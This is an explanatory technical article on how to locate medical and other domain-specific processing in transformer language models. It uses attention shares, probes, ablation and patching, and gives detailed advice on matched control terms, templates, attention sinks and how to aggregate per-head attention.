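# Locating domain-specific processing in transformer models with attention scores and layer-wise analysis

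## What a transformer layer does and what it means to locate domain processing

Large language models process text about medicine, law and other specialist fields with the same stack of layers they use for all other text. There are often several dozen layers, and each transforms a list of vectors a little further. Locating domain processing means finding out which layers are responsible for handling specialist content. Researchers commonly start by measuring how much attention each layer gives to domain terms (words or phrases with a specialist meaning in a field, such as "hydromyelia" in medicine) and examining the vectors each layer outputs.

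Researchers usually locate domain processing to learn where to intervene in a model. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, mapped where five models handle ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. They suggest that anyone who fine-tunes a model for medicine (trains it further on medical text), removes knowledge from it or corrects its biases should focus on the layers highlighted in the maps. Correcting a single error, such as an outdated dose, can also require knowing where to intervene, because some editing methods rewrite the weights of a chosen layer. Auditors of specialist models instead want to know whether a medical model differs internally from its general-purpose counterpart, or whether it encodes patient attributes that should not affect its answers.

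### From a sentence to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder models, which process text from left to right and predict one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the unfinished sentence "The scan showed hydromyelia, a disorder of the", a good model should predict "spinal". Common words usually have their own token, while rare terms are split into pieces. "Hydromyelia", a widening of the fluid-filled canal inside the spinal cord, might become "hyd", "romy" and "elia", though the split differs between models. With this split, and counting the comma, the unfinished sentence fills eleven token positions.

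The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Older designs add a second vector that marks the token's position. Most current designs encode position during the attention step instead, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model components. Each of the eleven positions then carries one vector up through the layers. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state of that position at that layer.

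At the start, the vector for "elia" holds nothing about "hyd" or "romy". It needs material from its neighbours, and attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the incoming vectors by three learned matrices, which gives every position a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the head computes

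softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

where d is the length of each query and key vector. The product QKᵀ holds one number for every pair of positions, high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing with the length of the vectors. M is the causal mask: it adds 0 for a pair in which the key comes from the same or an earlier position and minus infinity for a pair in which it comes from a later one, so no position receives anything from the text to its right. (Many authors leave M out of the formula and take it for granted.) The softmax exponentiates each number in a row and divides by the row's total, which leaves shares that add up to 1.

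Suppose that d is 64 and that the head's query at the final "the" has a dot product of 32 with the key of the opening "The", 24 with the key of "elia", 16 with the key of "disorder" and 0 with the keys of the other eight tokens. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 4, 3, 2 and 0. The softmax turns these into attention weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and, for each of the other eight tokens, 0.01. Strictly, an attention score is the number before the softmax (3 for "elia"), but Zhang and colleagues, like many others, use the phrase for the weight. The three pieces of "hydromyelia" together receive about 0.25, which is the term's attention share in this head at this position. The opening token receives more than twice as much. This is common because the first token often acts as an attention sink, a token that receives much attention but contributes little content.

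Because of the mask, "Hyd" cannot receive information from "elia", so only the last piece of a word can combine information from all the pieces. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, therefore follow earlier work in reading a term at its last token. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found heads in the lower layers of Llama 2-7B that bring information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones. These heads would do the same for any long word missing from the vocabulary, so activity around "hydromyelia" in a low layer may have nothing to do with medicine.

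An attention weight sets the relative amount of information a head copies from a token. What the head copies depends on its value matrix and on an output matrix that maps the result back to the model's full width. The layer then adds up the outputs of all its heads.

After attention, the MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, so any information it uses from other positions must already have been brought in by attention. It maps the vector h to a much wider one, applies a nonlinear function σ, and maps the result back to the original width: W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLP blocks often transform features and retrieve facts. In the example sentence, it is plausible that heads in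 lower layers assemble the term at "elia", MLP blocks at that position add what the model associates with it, including the spine, and a head in a later layer copies this to the final "the".

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

### What a hidden state inherits

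Neither the heads nor the MLP block replace the vector they receive. They add to it. If aₖ is the summed output of the heads in layer k at some position and mₖ the output of the MLP block there, the hidden state at layer 20 is

h₂₀ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₂₀ + m₂₀

with h₀ the embedding. Barez and colleagues write out the same sum, leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before each block. This running sum is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

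Suppose that one direction in this space represents "medical text", and that the MLP block of layer 3 writes 2 units along it at the token "elia". If no later layer writes along that direction, the hidden state still holds those 2 units at layers 4, 12 and 20. A classifier applied to layer 20 could then detect the information without error, even though layer 20 did not help produce it. Because the hidden state is a sum of contributions, a later layer can also remove the information. For example, layer 9 might write −2 units along the same direction and cancel the earlier 2.

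Subtracting the previous layer's output isolates what layer 20 added, since h₂₀ − h₁₉ = a₂₀ + m₂₀. But a₂₀ may consist of information that layer 3 wrote at "elia" and an attention head then copied to the final "the". In that case, layer 20 only moved the information, and the copying would cause a sudden jump in what a researcher can read at "the".

The output scores can be split up in the same way because, with the last normalisation held fixed, they are a linear function of the final hidden state. Suppose the score of "spinal" exceeds that of "heart" by 4, which makes "spinal" about 55 times as probable. If m₂₀ at the final position accounts for 1.5 of that difference, 1.5 is its direct contribution. This excludes the effect m₂₀ has by changing the input to layer 21 and later layers. That indirect effect may be larger than the direct one, or may even have the opposite sign.

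### Six claims about one layer

"Layer 20 processes medical information" can mean at least six things.

| Claim about layer 20 | Example | Measurement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable there | The hidden state at "elia" reveals that the term concerns the spine | A probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states), with controls |
| The layer attends to the term | At the final position, its heads give "hydromyelia" a quarter of their attention | Attention weights, compared with those for ordinary words |
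| The layer contributes directly to the answer | Its output raises "spinal" over "heart" by 1.5 | The layer's output multiplied by the model's output matrix |
| The answer fails without it (necessity) | With the layer's output gone, the model stops answering "spinal" | Ablation: removing or replacing the output |
| Restoring it brings the answer back (sufficiency) | A run about cardiomyopathy answers "spinal" once it receives layer 20's state from the hydromyelia run | Activation patching: copying a state from one run into another |
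| Changing it is an effective way to change the model | Retraining layer 20 alone corrects an error about hydromyelia and leaves other answers intact | A trial edit or fine-tuning run, repeated on other layers |

Decodability is the easiest of these to establish and the weakest evidence of what a layer does. *MedProb* (2026) probed models that answer questions about medical images and found clinical information decodable from very early layers in most of them. It also found a wide gap between the information present in a model and the information the model used. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes on the last ten layers averaged 82% on a set of pathology questions, while the model answered 62% correctly when prompted. A probe learns from labelled examples and the prompted model had none, so some of those 20 points may come from the probe's training. Still, we would expect such a gap if, as Barez and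 colleagues warn, a hidden state can hold information that later computation never uses.

Attention weights show where a head takes its input from, but not whether that input affects the answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which removing heavily attended tokens often made little difference. They treat attention patterns as a source of hypotheses to test with interventions.

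Direct contribution has the advantage of being tied to a particular answer. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies a version of it to single heads. It sorts prompts by subject category and inspects what each head adds to the output scores at the final position, to see whether some heads favour certain topics. But the measure misses a lot, because only the final position feeds the prediction. An MLP block that supplies "spine" at "elia" therefore has a direct contribution of zero, however much the answer depends on it.

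Necessity and sufficiency are the causal claims. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Patching tests a weaker form of sufficiency, because it leaves the rest of the model running and shows only that a state is enough given everything around it. A component can also be sufficient without being necessary. If layers 14 and 20 can each supply "spinal", removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher who relies only on removing single layers will miss both.

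The opposite error is to conclude that a layer does specifically medical processing because the model gets the medical answer wrong without it. Layer 2 may be necessary for this answer because the model needs it to process any text. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) measured contributions in a model whose layers each contain several alternative MLP blocks, or "experts". The first layers were important in every domain tested, while in the later layers the pattern of expert contributions differed sharply between domains. Removing a layer provides evidence of medical processing only if it harms performance less on non-medical text than on medical text.

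The sixth claim does not follow from the other five. Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher can identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and still lack reliable control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for a change. The sixth claim still matters most for fine-tuning or editing, but an auditor who only wants to know whether a model encodes a patient's sex needs to establish only the first.

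Published maps tend to mix these claims. Marinescu and colleagues combine four measures: how well hidden states cluster by topic, how sensitive the output is to each layer's weights, what removing a layer does, and what patching it does. They are more confident that a layer stores the knowledge when the four agree. Agreement does help, but disagreement is harder to interpret, because a layer can score high on clustering and low on removal without either measurement being wrong. Their map of Llama3.3-70B places knowledge of diseases in layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37, and these two ranges may do different jobs.

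### Identifying a field and extracting its facts

The word "information" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the domain of a text, such as medicine, or to domain knowledge, such as what hydromyelia affects or what a drug treats. A model can identify the domain without being able to extract the knowledge. In the example sentence, "scan" and "disorder" are enough to identify the field even if "hydromyelia" never appeared in the model's training data, so a probe that separates medical from legal sentences almost perfectly may not rely on the term at all.

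Some of the best evidence for specialised components concerns the first ability. Ferrando and Voita scored every head and MLP block in Llama 2-7B by how close its output is to the sum it contributes to, and averaged the scores over sentences from different domains. The most important heads for addition problems were among the least important on general web text, and code and non-English text each had important heads of their own. Some of the code heads promote tokens such as "iOS" and "Xcode". These results are good evidence that certain heads matter mainly for certain kinds of text, but not that those heads supply facts, since "Xcode" fits the topic without answering a particular question.

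Sharma and colleagues found evidence that a model can produce plenty of a field's vocabulary without being any better at finding the right word. They trained copies of Llama2-7B further on different fields, some close to artificial intelligence research and some far from it, and then tested them all on artificial intelligence research. They gave each model unfinished sentences from research papers and recorded how high it ranked the correct technical term. They also measured the attribute rate at the last layer, which is the percentage of the model's top 50 output words that belong to a list of words related to the term. The ranks correlated closely with ranks on a separate set of completion questions (r = 0.97 in one version), but the attribute rate did not correlate with them. The experiment covered research papers rather than medicine and used only the last layer, so it does not show how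 the attribute rate performs from layer to layer.

Comparing medical sentences with sports reports can locate the layers that respond differently to the two fields. To find where the model extracts a fact, a researcher has to keep the field constant and vary the fact, for instance by comparing a sentence about "hydromyelia" with one about "cardiomyopathy", where both are medical and only the right answer changes.

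## Choosing the domain terms and the texts to compare them with

Any comparison needs a list of terms, and sentences to put them in. The terms can come from expert annotators, from a program that extracts phrases from a corpus, or from texts in which lay readers marked the words they found hard.

### Where the terms come from

*README* (Yao, Kantu and colleagues, 2023) provides a large expert-made list of medical terms. Six experts from medicine, nursing and neighbouring fields read 18,178 sentences from hospital records and labelled the terms that a reader with a seventh-grade education would struggle with. This gave 51,623 distinct pairs of a term and a plain-language definition, with 308,242 mentions in context. In a check on twenty new sentences, the annotators agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

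However, README's experts labelled terms by difficulty, not by field. They left out "heart", "muscle" and "pain" because everybody knows them, and included "negative", "evidence" and "intact" because doctors use them often. When in doubt, they labelled the term. Contrasting README terms with all other words therefore means comparing hard or clinical-sounding words with easy ones, some of which are plainly medical.

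Automatic methods can select the wrong terms. Kwon, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *MedJEx* that looking words up in a medical vocabulary database also returns "water" and "fat", while selecting rare words misses "shock", which is common in everyday English but has a different meaning in a hospital. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, filtered part of README by meaning instead. They turned definitions into vectors and kept a term as jargon only if its medical definition had a cosine similarity below 0.5 to every everyday sense in Wiktionary (identical directions score 1, unrelated ones about 0). This left 5,977 jargon entries and 2,095 non-jargon ones. Their rule counts any sense without a technical tag as everyday, so one missing tag can put a medical term among the non-jargon controls. Checking a sample by hand can help catch these errors.

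Many fields have no annotated list of terms. For their experiment on artificial intelligence research, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, extract keywords from paper abstracts. Their pipeline joins words that occur together unusually often into phrases of two to seven words, then drops phrases with digits, function words or general academic vocabulary such as "method". It keeps about 300 keywords per field, of which half are two words long, 30% three words, 15% four and 5% longer. If two keywords have a cosine similarity above 0.85, it merges them and keeps the shorter.

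For each keyword, the pipeline then gathers sentences from full papers with a similarity of at least 0.5 to the keyword and treats them as one document. Each document yields a list of related words, in two versions. The term frequency (TF) version uses plain counts and excludes words found in more than 80% of the documents. The TF-IDF version multiplies each count by a weight that falls as more documents contain the word, and lowers the cut-off to 50%. In scikit-learn, the software library they used, the default weight for a word found in n of N documents is

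ln((1 + N)/(1 + n)) + 1

With 300 documents, a word found in 9 of them gets a weight of 4.4 and a word found in 140 gets 1.8, so each occurrence of the rarer word counts about two and a half times as much. Both versions keep only words that score at least the average for their keyword and have a similarity of at least 0.3 to that keyword.

The pipeline needs few resources and is repeatable, but it would need changes for medicine. It only accepts phrases of two or more words, so "hydromyelia" could never become a keyword, and its ban on digits would remove "vitamin B12". Some of the published keywords are fragments, such as "graph neural". The similarity thresholds also make part of the selection depend on another language model, and they may exclude words whose everyday meaning is far from the field.

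Jiang and Xu (2024), in *MedReadMe*, had lay annotators mark difficult passages in 4,520 sentences from 15 medical sources and sort them into seven categories. The set is smaller than README and the annotators agreed less (a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 before adjudication), but the categories separate difficult non-medical words from medical terms. These non-medical words, about 10% of the marked passages (roughly 940), make good controls because they come from the same kind of text. Only 0.5% of the passages, fewer than 60, are ordinary words with a special medical sense. README is the better source for those, since its experts looked for them deliberately and labelled words such as "resident" and "accommodate".

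### What else differs between the two groups

Suppose a researcher compares "hydromyelia" in a hospital note with "bicycle" in a news story and finds a layer where the two look very different. The words come from different fields, but they also differ in frequency, number of tokens, position and surrounding text, any of which could produce the result. Published studies do not always rule out these other causes. Keng and Sun, for instance, do not describe matching their jargon and non-jargon terms on frequency, token count or position.

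A layer may process "hydromyelia" differently only because the word is rare in the training data, not because it is medical. Comparing it with an equally rare word from outside medicine, such as "skulduggery", controls for this. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers usually have to estimate word frequency from a general corpus. Such counts mislead for words like "shock", which has an everyday meaning as well as a medical one. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a score that depends on context. They hid the term from a model trained to fill gaps and averaged the negative log probabilities that the model gave to the term's tokens.

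A similar check works with a decoder, using the probability of the term given the text before it. Here it is safer to sum the surprisal (negative natural log probability) of the term's pieces than to average it. If the three pieces of "hydromyelia" have probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.9, their average surprisal is 2.6. A one-piece word with a probability of 0.05 has a surprisal of 3.0, so it looks more surprising than "hydromyelia" although it is about 110 times as likely.

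Rare terms are also usually split into more tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) found that in layers 1–2, the last token of a split word attends more to the tokens just before it than a single-token word does, and that in the following layers it attends less.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) confirmed by intervention that early layers join the pieces of a split word. The experiments used artificially split words in Llama 2-7B, some of which the model reassembles well ("po" + "or") and some badly ("err" + "or"). Copying the attention output of a single early layer from a good run into a bad one closed 53% of the gap to the well-assembled word. A comparable test on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" closed about 6%. Across twelve models, the joining took one to five layers in those with rotary position encoding, now the common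 design, and five to ten in those with an older design. A "medical" effect that appears only in these layers is suspect until a comparison with split non-medical words shows that it is specific to medical terms.

The term and its control should have the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer on the text exactly as it will appear. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "Hawaii", which takes up two tokens in Llama 2-7B with a capital letter and four without. Attention shares depend on the token count. A head that spread its attention evenly over eleven tokens would give 27% to a three-token term and 9% to a one-token word.

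A stricter control, which Busigin and Pinter used, is to pair words that end in the same token. Both words then start from the same embedding at the last token, so any difference there must have come from earlier tokens. Shuffling word pieces into nonsense words of the right length adds another difference, because one word is real and the other isn't. Kaplan and colleagues could tell real words from shuffled ones with up to 89% accuracy in the middle layers of Llama 2-7B.

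Position affects attention weights because the causal mask limits each token to itself and the tokens before it. The tenth token's attention is spread over ten tokens and the fortieth's over forty, so the average weight falls from 0.1 to 0.025 regardless of content. Terms and controls should be the same distance from the start of the text and from the position where the researcher reads the result. Neither should come first, because it would then act as an attention sink.

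### One template for every field, and several templates

Format is the easiest confound to miss, because medical and non-medical texts usually come from different datasets. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three types of reasoning, each represented by a different question set. At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate. A probe for the source of the question was also 100% accurate, which was inevitable because each type had its own source. After the researchers statistically removed source, number of answer options and response length from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance.

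Their conclusion that the probes had detected only format is too strong, because removing everything that distinguishes the three sources also removes any real difference between the three types of reasoning. The accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the probes had detected format or reasoning. No later correction can separate two properties that always occur together, so the researcher has to separate them when building the texts.

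*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies whether models recognise that someone is testing them. It pairs each purpose a prompt can have (test or real use) with each format (benchmark or casual), partly by having a model rewrite real users' requests as benchmark questions. A similar design here would use medical and legal content, each written both as case notes and as encyclopedia entries. For single terms, it is simpler to put every term, from every field, into the same sentence.

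One template sentence is not enough, though. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrapped the same tasks in 36 combinations of wording and derived from each combination a direction in the hidden states meant to represent "this is a test". Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for two from different wordings. Across four models, the correlation between model size and the resulting score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording. Noël estimates that adding tasks would hardly improve the reliability of such a score, while adding wordings would improve it a lot. A "medical" direction built from differences between averages could have the same weakness, so it makes sense to run the full list of terms through five or ten templates before adding more terms.

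### Separating "medical" from "technical"

Even a well-matched medical term differs from a word like "skulduggery" because it is technical, so a second technical field is needed as a comparison. Keng and Sun used materials science. They also used general yes-or-no reading questions to identify components that only help with the answer format. If a layer responds equally to "hydromyelia" and "embrittlement" (a metal's loss of toughness), it may handle specialist vocabulary in general.

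Ordinary words with a specialist sense allow the closest match, because the spelling, tokens and overall frequency stay the same. In "The surgeon looked at the muscle and saw the tears", the word "tears" has its medical sense. Replacing "muscle" with "widow" turns the tears into drops, and replacing it with "sleeve" turns them into rips in cloth. All three sentences mention a surgeon, so a layer that registers only a medical setting should give similar results for them, while a layer that registers the medical sense should give a different result for the "muscle" sentence. The deciding word has to come before "tears", because the model cannot use later words to interpret it.

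### Which position to read

To study how a model represents a term, researchers usually use the term's last token. Results from Kaplan and colleagues support this choice. Their classifier for telling real words from shuffled ones was up to 89% accurate at the last token but reached only 61% at the token before it. Averaging over all the tokens is a poor substitute when terms differ in length. For example, if only the last token carries 2 units along a "medical" direction, the average is 0.67 for a three-token term and 2 for a one-token term.

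The last token of the prompt is the better position for studying what the model uses for its answer. When the prompts share a template, this token is the same word in every sentence, so its own embedding cannot reveal the term. A jump at this token may only reflect information copied from earlier in the prompt, so it helps to record the term's position as well. Results at the last token can still depend on the template. When Noël switched from averaging over the prompt to reading its last token, directions from different wordings still had a similarity of only 0.35.

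### Selecting on one set and testing on another

Llama-3.1-8B, the model family in Keng and Sun's study, has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks. Suppose none of these 1,056 components has anything to do with medicine, and a researcher scores each on 100 yes-or-no questions. The scores would scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are independent, the best would be about 66% by luck. On 100 new questions, that component would score about 50%.

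Using more questions reduces the problem. Keng and Sun ranked components and tested their removal on the same questions, but they had at least 1,495, so luck should add only about 3 points to the best score. With a small set of questions, a separate test set is essential, including when choosing a layer, a similarity threshold or a list of terms.

The training and test sets should be split by term rather than by sentence. Each README term has about six mentions on average, so a random split of the mentions would put most of the common terms in both sets. Yao and colleagues kept the 1,000 terms they used for evaluation out of their training data. Related terms such as "hydromyelia" and "syringomyelia", which may share word pieces, should also go in the same set. Reserving one or two templates for the test set shows whether a result still holds with new wording.

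### A small test set

The table shows a minimal set, with invented piece counts and scores. The first five terms fill the gap in "The report described …, which affects the", and the last three rows use the surgeon sentence. The score can be any measurement taken at the last piece of the term, scaled so that ordinary words average 1.

| Term | Field or sense | Pieces | Frequency | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
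|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hydromyelia | Medicine | 3 | Rare | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| cardiomyopathy | Medicine, different fact | 3 | Rare | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| embrittlement | Materials science | 3 | Rare | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| skulduggery | Everyday | 3 | Rare | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| asthma | Medicine | 1 | Common | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| tears (muscle) | Medical sense | 1 | Common | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
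| tears (widow) | Everyday sense | 1 | Common | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| tears (sleeve) | Everyday sense | 1 | Common | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In a real study, each row would represent a group of terms. With forty matched pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.08, which is small enough to establish a gap of 0.8 but not one of 0.1.

Layer 2 scores high for every word with three pieces, including "skulduggery", so it is probably joining word pieces. Layer 12 scores high for rare technical terms from both fields but not for "asthma", which suggests that it responds to specialist vocabulary rather than to medicine. Only layer 20's scores track whether a term is medical. But they are about the same for all three kinds of tears, so the word "surgeon" may be enough to raise the score. Replacing "surgeon" with "tailor" would test this. Comparing only "hydromyelia"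 with "bicycle" would have made all three layers look specific to medicine.

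## Measuring how much attention each layer gives to domain terms

To measure attention to domain terms, a researcher runs each test sentence through the model and saves the attention weights of every head in every layer. The researcher then adds up the weights on the term's tokens in each head and averages these sums over the positions that attend to the term, the heads in a layer, and the test sentences. This gives one number per layer, which the researcher can plot beside the same number for the control words. Each step involves a choice that can change the shape of the plot.

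### Extracting the weights

Most software computes attention with fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which work through the text in small blocks and return each head's output without ever storing the full matrix of weights. To get the attention weights from Hugging Face's Transformers library, the researcher has to load the model with the slower "eager" implementation and request them. For a text of 2,048 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads produces about 4.3 billion weights, or 8.6 GB at 16-bit precision. With long texts it is better to reduce each layer's matrices to the few sums needed and discard the rest.

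Each row of an extracted matrix should sum to 1. If it doesn't, the likely causes are dropout left on or a tool that returned scores from before the softmax. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, however, the weights on the text sum to less than 1 because each head adds a learned number to the denominator of its softmax.

Some models also have layers that need separate treatment. Google's Gemma 2 alternates ordinary attention layers with sliding-window layers, whose heads attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. A term further back gets zero weight in those layers regardless of its meaning, so the texts should be shorter than the window. Linear-attention layers compress the earlier text into a running state and have no softmax weights to extract.

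For models without attention weights, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, instead measure how strongly the output scores at each later position change when a token's embedding changes slightly, and add up the sizes of these changes. In four Mamba models, which have no attention mechanism, this influence had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.47 with the attention that transformers gave to the same tokens. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.50, when the influence was measured in a small transformer. Because the measure covers the whole model, it does not show which layer was involved.

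### Attention share and its baseline

Let A(q, j) be the weight that position q gives to token j in one head, and T the set of the term's tokens. The term's attention share at q is

share = Σ A(q, j) over all j in T

*Detecting ESG topics using domain-specific language models and data augmentation approaches* (Nugent, Stelea and Leidner, 2020), an early study of financial news, used the same rule for words split into pieces. It summed the attention weights to a word's pieces and averaged the weights from them, so the attention from each word still added up to 1.

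The raw share is hard to interpret because so much attention goes to the first token. Researchers therefore often drop that token, and sometimes punctuation, and compute a filtered share, which is the attention on T divided by the attention on K, the set of tokens kept. If the head spread its attention evenly over K, the term would get a share equal to the number of tokens in T divided by the number in K, called the uniform baseline. Dividing the filtered share by this baseline shows whether the term gets more attention than its length alone would give it.

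Suppose an attention head at the last position of a 12-token text gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, 0.12 to a three-token term, 0.04 to a punctuation mark and a total of 0.24 to the seven other words.

| Tokens kept | Term's share | Uniform baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Without the first token | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Without the first token and punctuation | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.11 |

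The raw share suggests that the head neglects the term, and the filtered share suggests that it devotes a third of its attention to it. Both impressions are wrong. Each piece of the term gets 0.04, compared with 0.034 for each of the other words, so the head has only a slight preference for the term. (The punctuation mark gets as much as each piece of the term.)

Filtering can also inflate the result. A second head might give 0.97 of its attention to the first token, 0.024 to the term and 0.006 to the other words. Its filtered share would be 0.80, although it hardly attends to the term. Averaging the filtered shares of the two heads gives 0.57, while adding up the attention of both heads before dividing gives 0.144/0.39, or 0.37. The second method is safer because it prevents nearly inactive heads from dominating the result.

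### Why the first token gets so much attention

Attention sinks have little to do with what the first token means, and they appear even in sequences of random tokens. A common explanation, described in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to assign its full attention even when no token is relevant. Early tokens are well placed to receive this attention because, as *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, every later position can attend to them.

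*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how the attention sink forms in Llama 2-7B. Because of the causal mask, the first token can only attend to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every later token gets an average of several value vectors, which evens out extreme values. A few neurons in an early MLP block respond strongly to the first token's unaveraged vector and write huge values into a handful of dimensions. From around layer 2, other tokens' queries match the first token's resulting key. To test this account, the researchers blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, and it became a new sink. Amplifying the variance of its attention output had the same effect, but scaling up the whole vector did not.

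Sinks can probably form in other ways too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, changed how a model normalises its hidden states and found that the huge values disappeared while the sinks remained. They attribute sinks mainly to the size of the attention heads and the length of the training texts, and argue that sinks push some heads towards nearby tokens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identified a set of components that produce the sink in GPT-2, but each component is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks.

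When measuring attention to terms, whether a sink carries content matters more than what causes it. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision models. In one kind, the sink's value vector was less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, so a head that attended to it added almost nothing to the residual stream. In the other, the value vector had a normal length and the head gave many positions the same update. Dropping the first kind from the calculation loses almost nothing, but dropping the second leaves out part of what the head does. Comparing the length of the first token's value vector with those of other tokens would show which kind a language model has, though this test has so far been validated only on vision models and toy tasks.

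Dropping the first token may not remove every attention sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks on other tokens, mostly starting in the middle layers and lasting for a varying number of layers. A sink on a domain term would make the layer look specialised in that domain. If the attention share jumps for one term in one template but not for similar terms or in other templates, a secondary sink is a likely reason.

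Sinks also distort comparisons between layers. If the first token's weight in the 12-token example fell from 0.60 to 0.30 in another layer and the other tokens kept their proportions, the term's raw share would rise from 0.12 to 0.21, but its filtered share would stay at 0.33. A plot of raw shares by layer can therefore show mostly the inverse of the sink's weight. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since gated attention and other designs listed in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) weaken sinks.

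### Position, grammar and other reasons for a high share

Even without a sink, the causal mask raises the scores of early tokens when the researcher averages over the whole text. In a text of 40 tokens, 39 positions can attend to the second token but only 11 to the thirtieth. If every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could attend to, the second token would receive 0.082 on average and the thirtieth 0.008. Averaging only over the positions that can attend to each token narrows the gap to 0.084 against 0.029. The researcher therefore has to calculate the uniform baseline separately for each position. As another correction, Maiorca and colleagues rank the tokens by the attention they receive, divide the text into 50 sections and subtract each section's average.

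Reading attention only from the last position avoids this problem, but it may favor nearby words. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "In the periodic table of elements, the group of sodium is" for 50 chemical elements, and averaged the attention from "is" over all the heads in each layer. It reports a focus on the important tokens in the intermediate layers. But the element always comes directly before "is", so a head that attends to the previous token would also give it a high share. The study also describes attention in later layers as more evenly distributed, even though its entropy was lower there, which means it was more concentrated. One possible explanation is that a sink took most of the attention and the other tokens shared the rest about equally. A plot of the filtered share would show whether this happened.

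Ordinary words can also produce a rise in the middle layers. *LayerCake* (2025) classified the tokens in general questions as punctuation, conceptual or functional, and measured how much attention each type received from the first token of Llama 2-7B's answer. Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0–4. Attention shifted towards conceptual tokens in layers 5–16 and increased again in layers 28–31. Medical terms are conceptual tokens, so a researcher who plots only medical terms might find the same curve and wrongly conclude that it shows where medical processing happens.

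Much of the attention a token receives depends on the text rather than the model. Maiorca and colleagues measured this attention in 67 models on 850 documents, summed over all heads and layers. After they removed the effect of position, each model's ranking of the tokens in a document correlated at 0.87 with the average of the other models. The correlation with rankings from a different document was close to zero. In English prose, a word's grammatical role predicted its attention best, followed by surface features such as length and capitalisation, then predictability, then frequency. Together these predicted the ranking only partly (a correlation of 0.52), but grammatical role is still worth matching, so if "hydromyelia" is the object of its sentence, the control word should be an object too.

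They also multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector the head would write from that token. This takes one extra calculation per token and head, and it discounts attention sinks that carry no content. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it raised the correlation between attention and influence on the output from 0.53 to 0.64, which makes the weighted share a better default than the plain one. However, the weighting ignores the vector's direction, so it cannot distinguish medical content from other content with a vector of the same length.

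### What averaging over heads hides

If one of a layer's 32 heads gives a term 0.76 of its attention and the other 31 give it 0.02 each, the layer's average is 0.043. A layer in which every head gave the term 0.043 would look the same on the plot.

Some heads are this focused. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked for heads that attend to the word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. In Pythia-14M, a very small model, one head in layer 3 gave this word 0.76 of its attention on average, about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for the model's heads. The larger Pythia-410M had more heads with unusually high attention to the word, in various layers. A layer average would have made the head in Pythia-14M harder to detect, and might have shown no clear peak in Pythia-410M.

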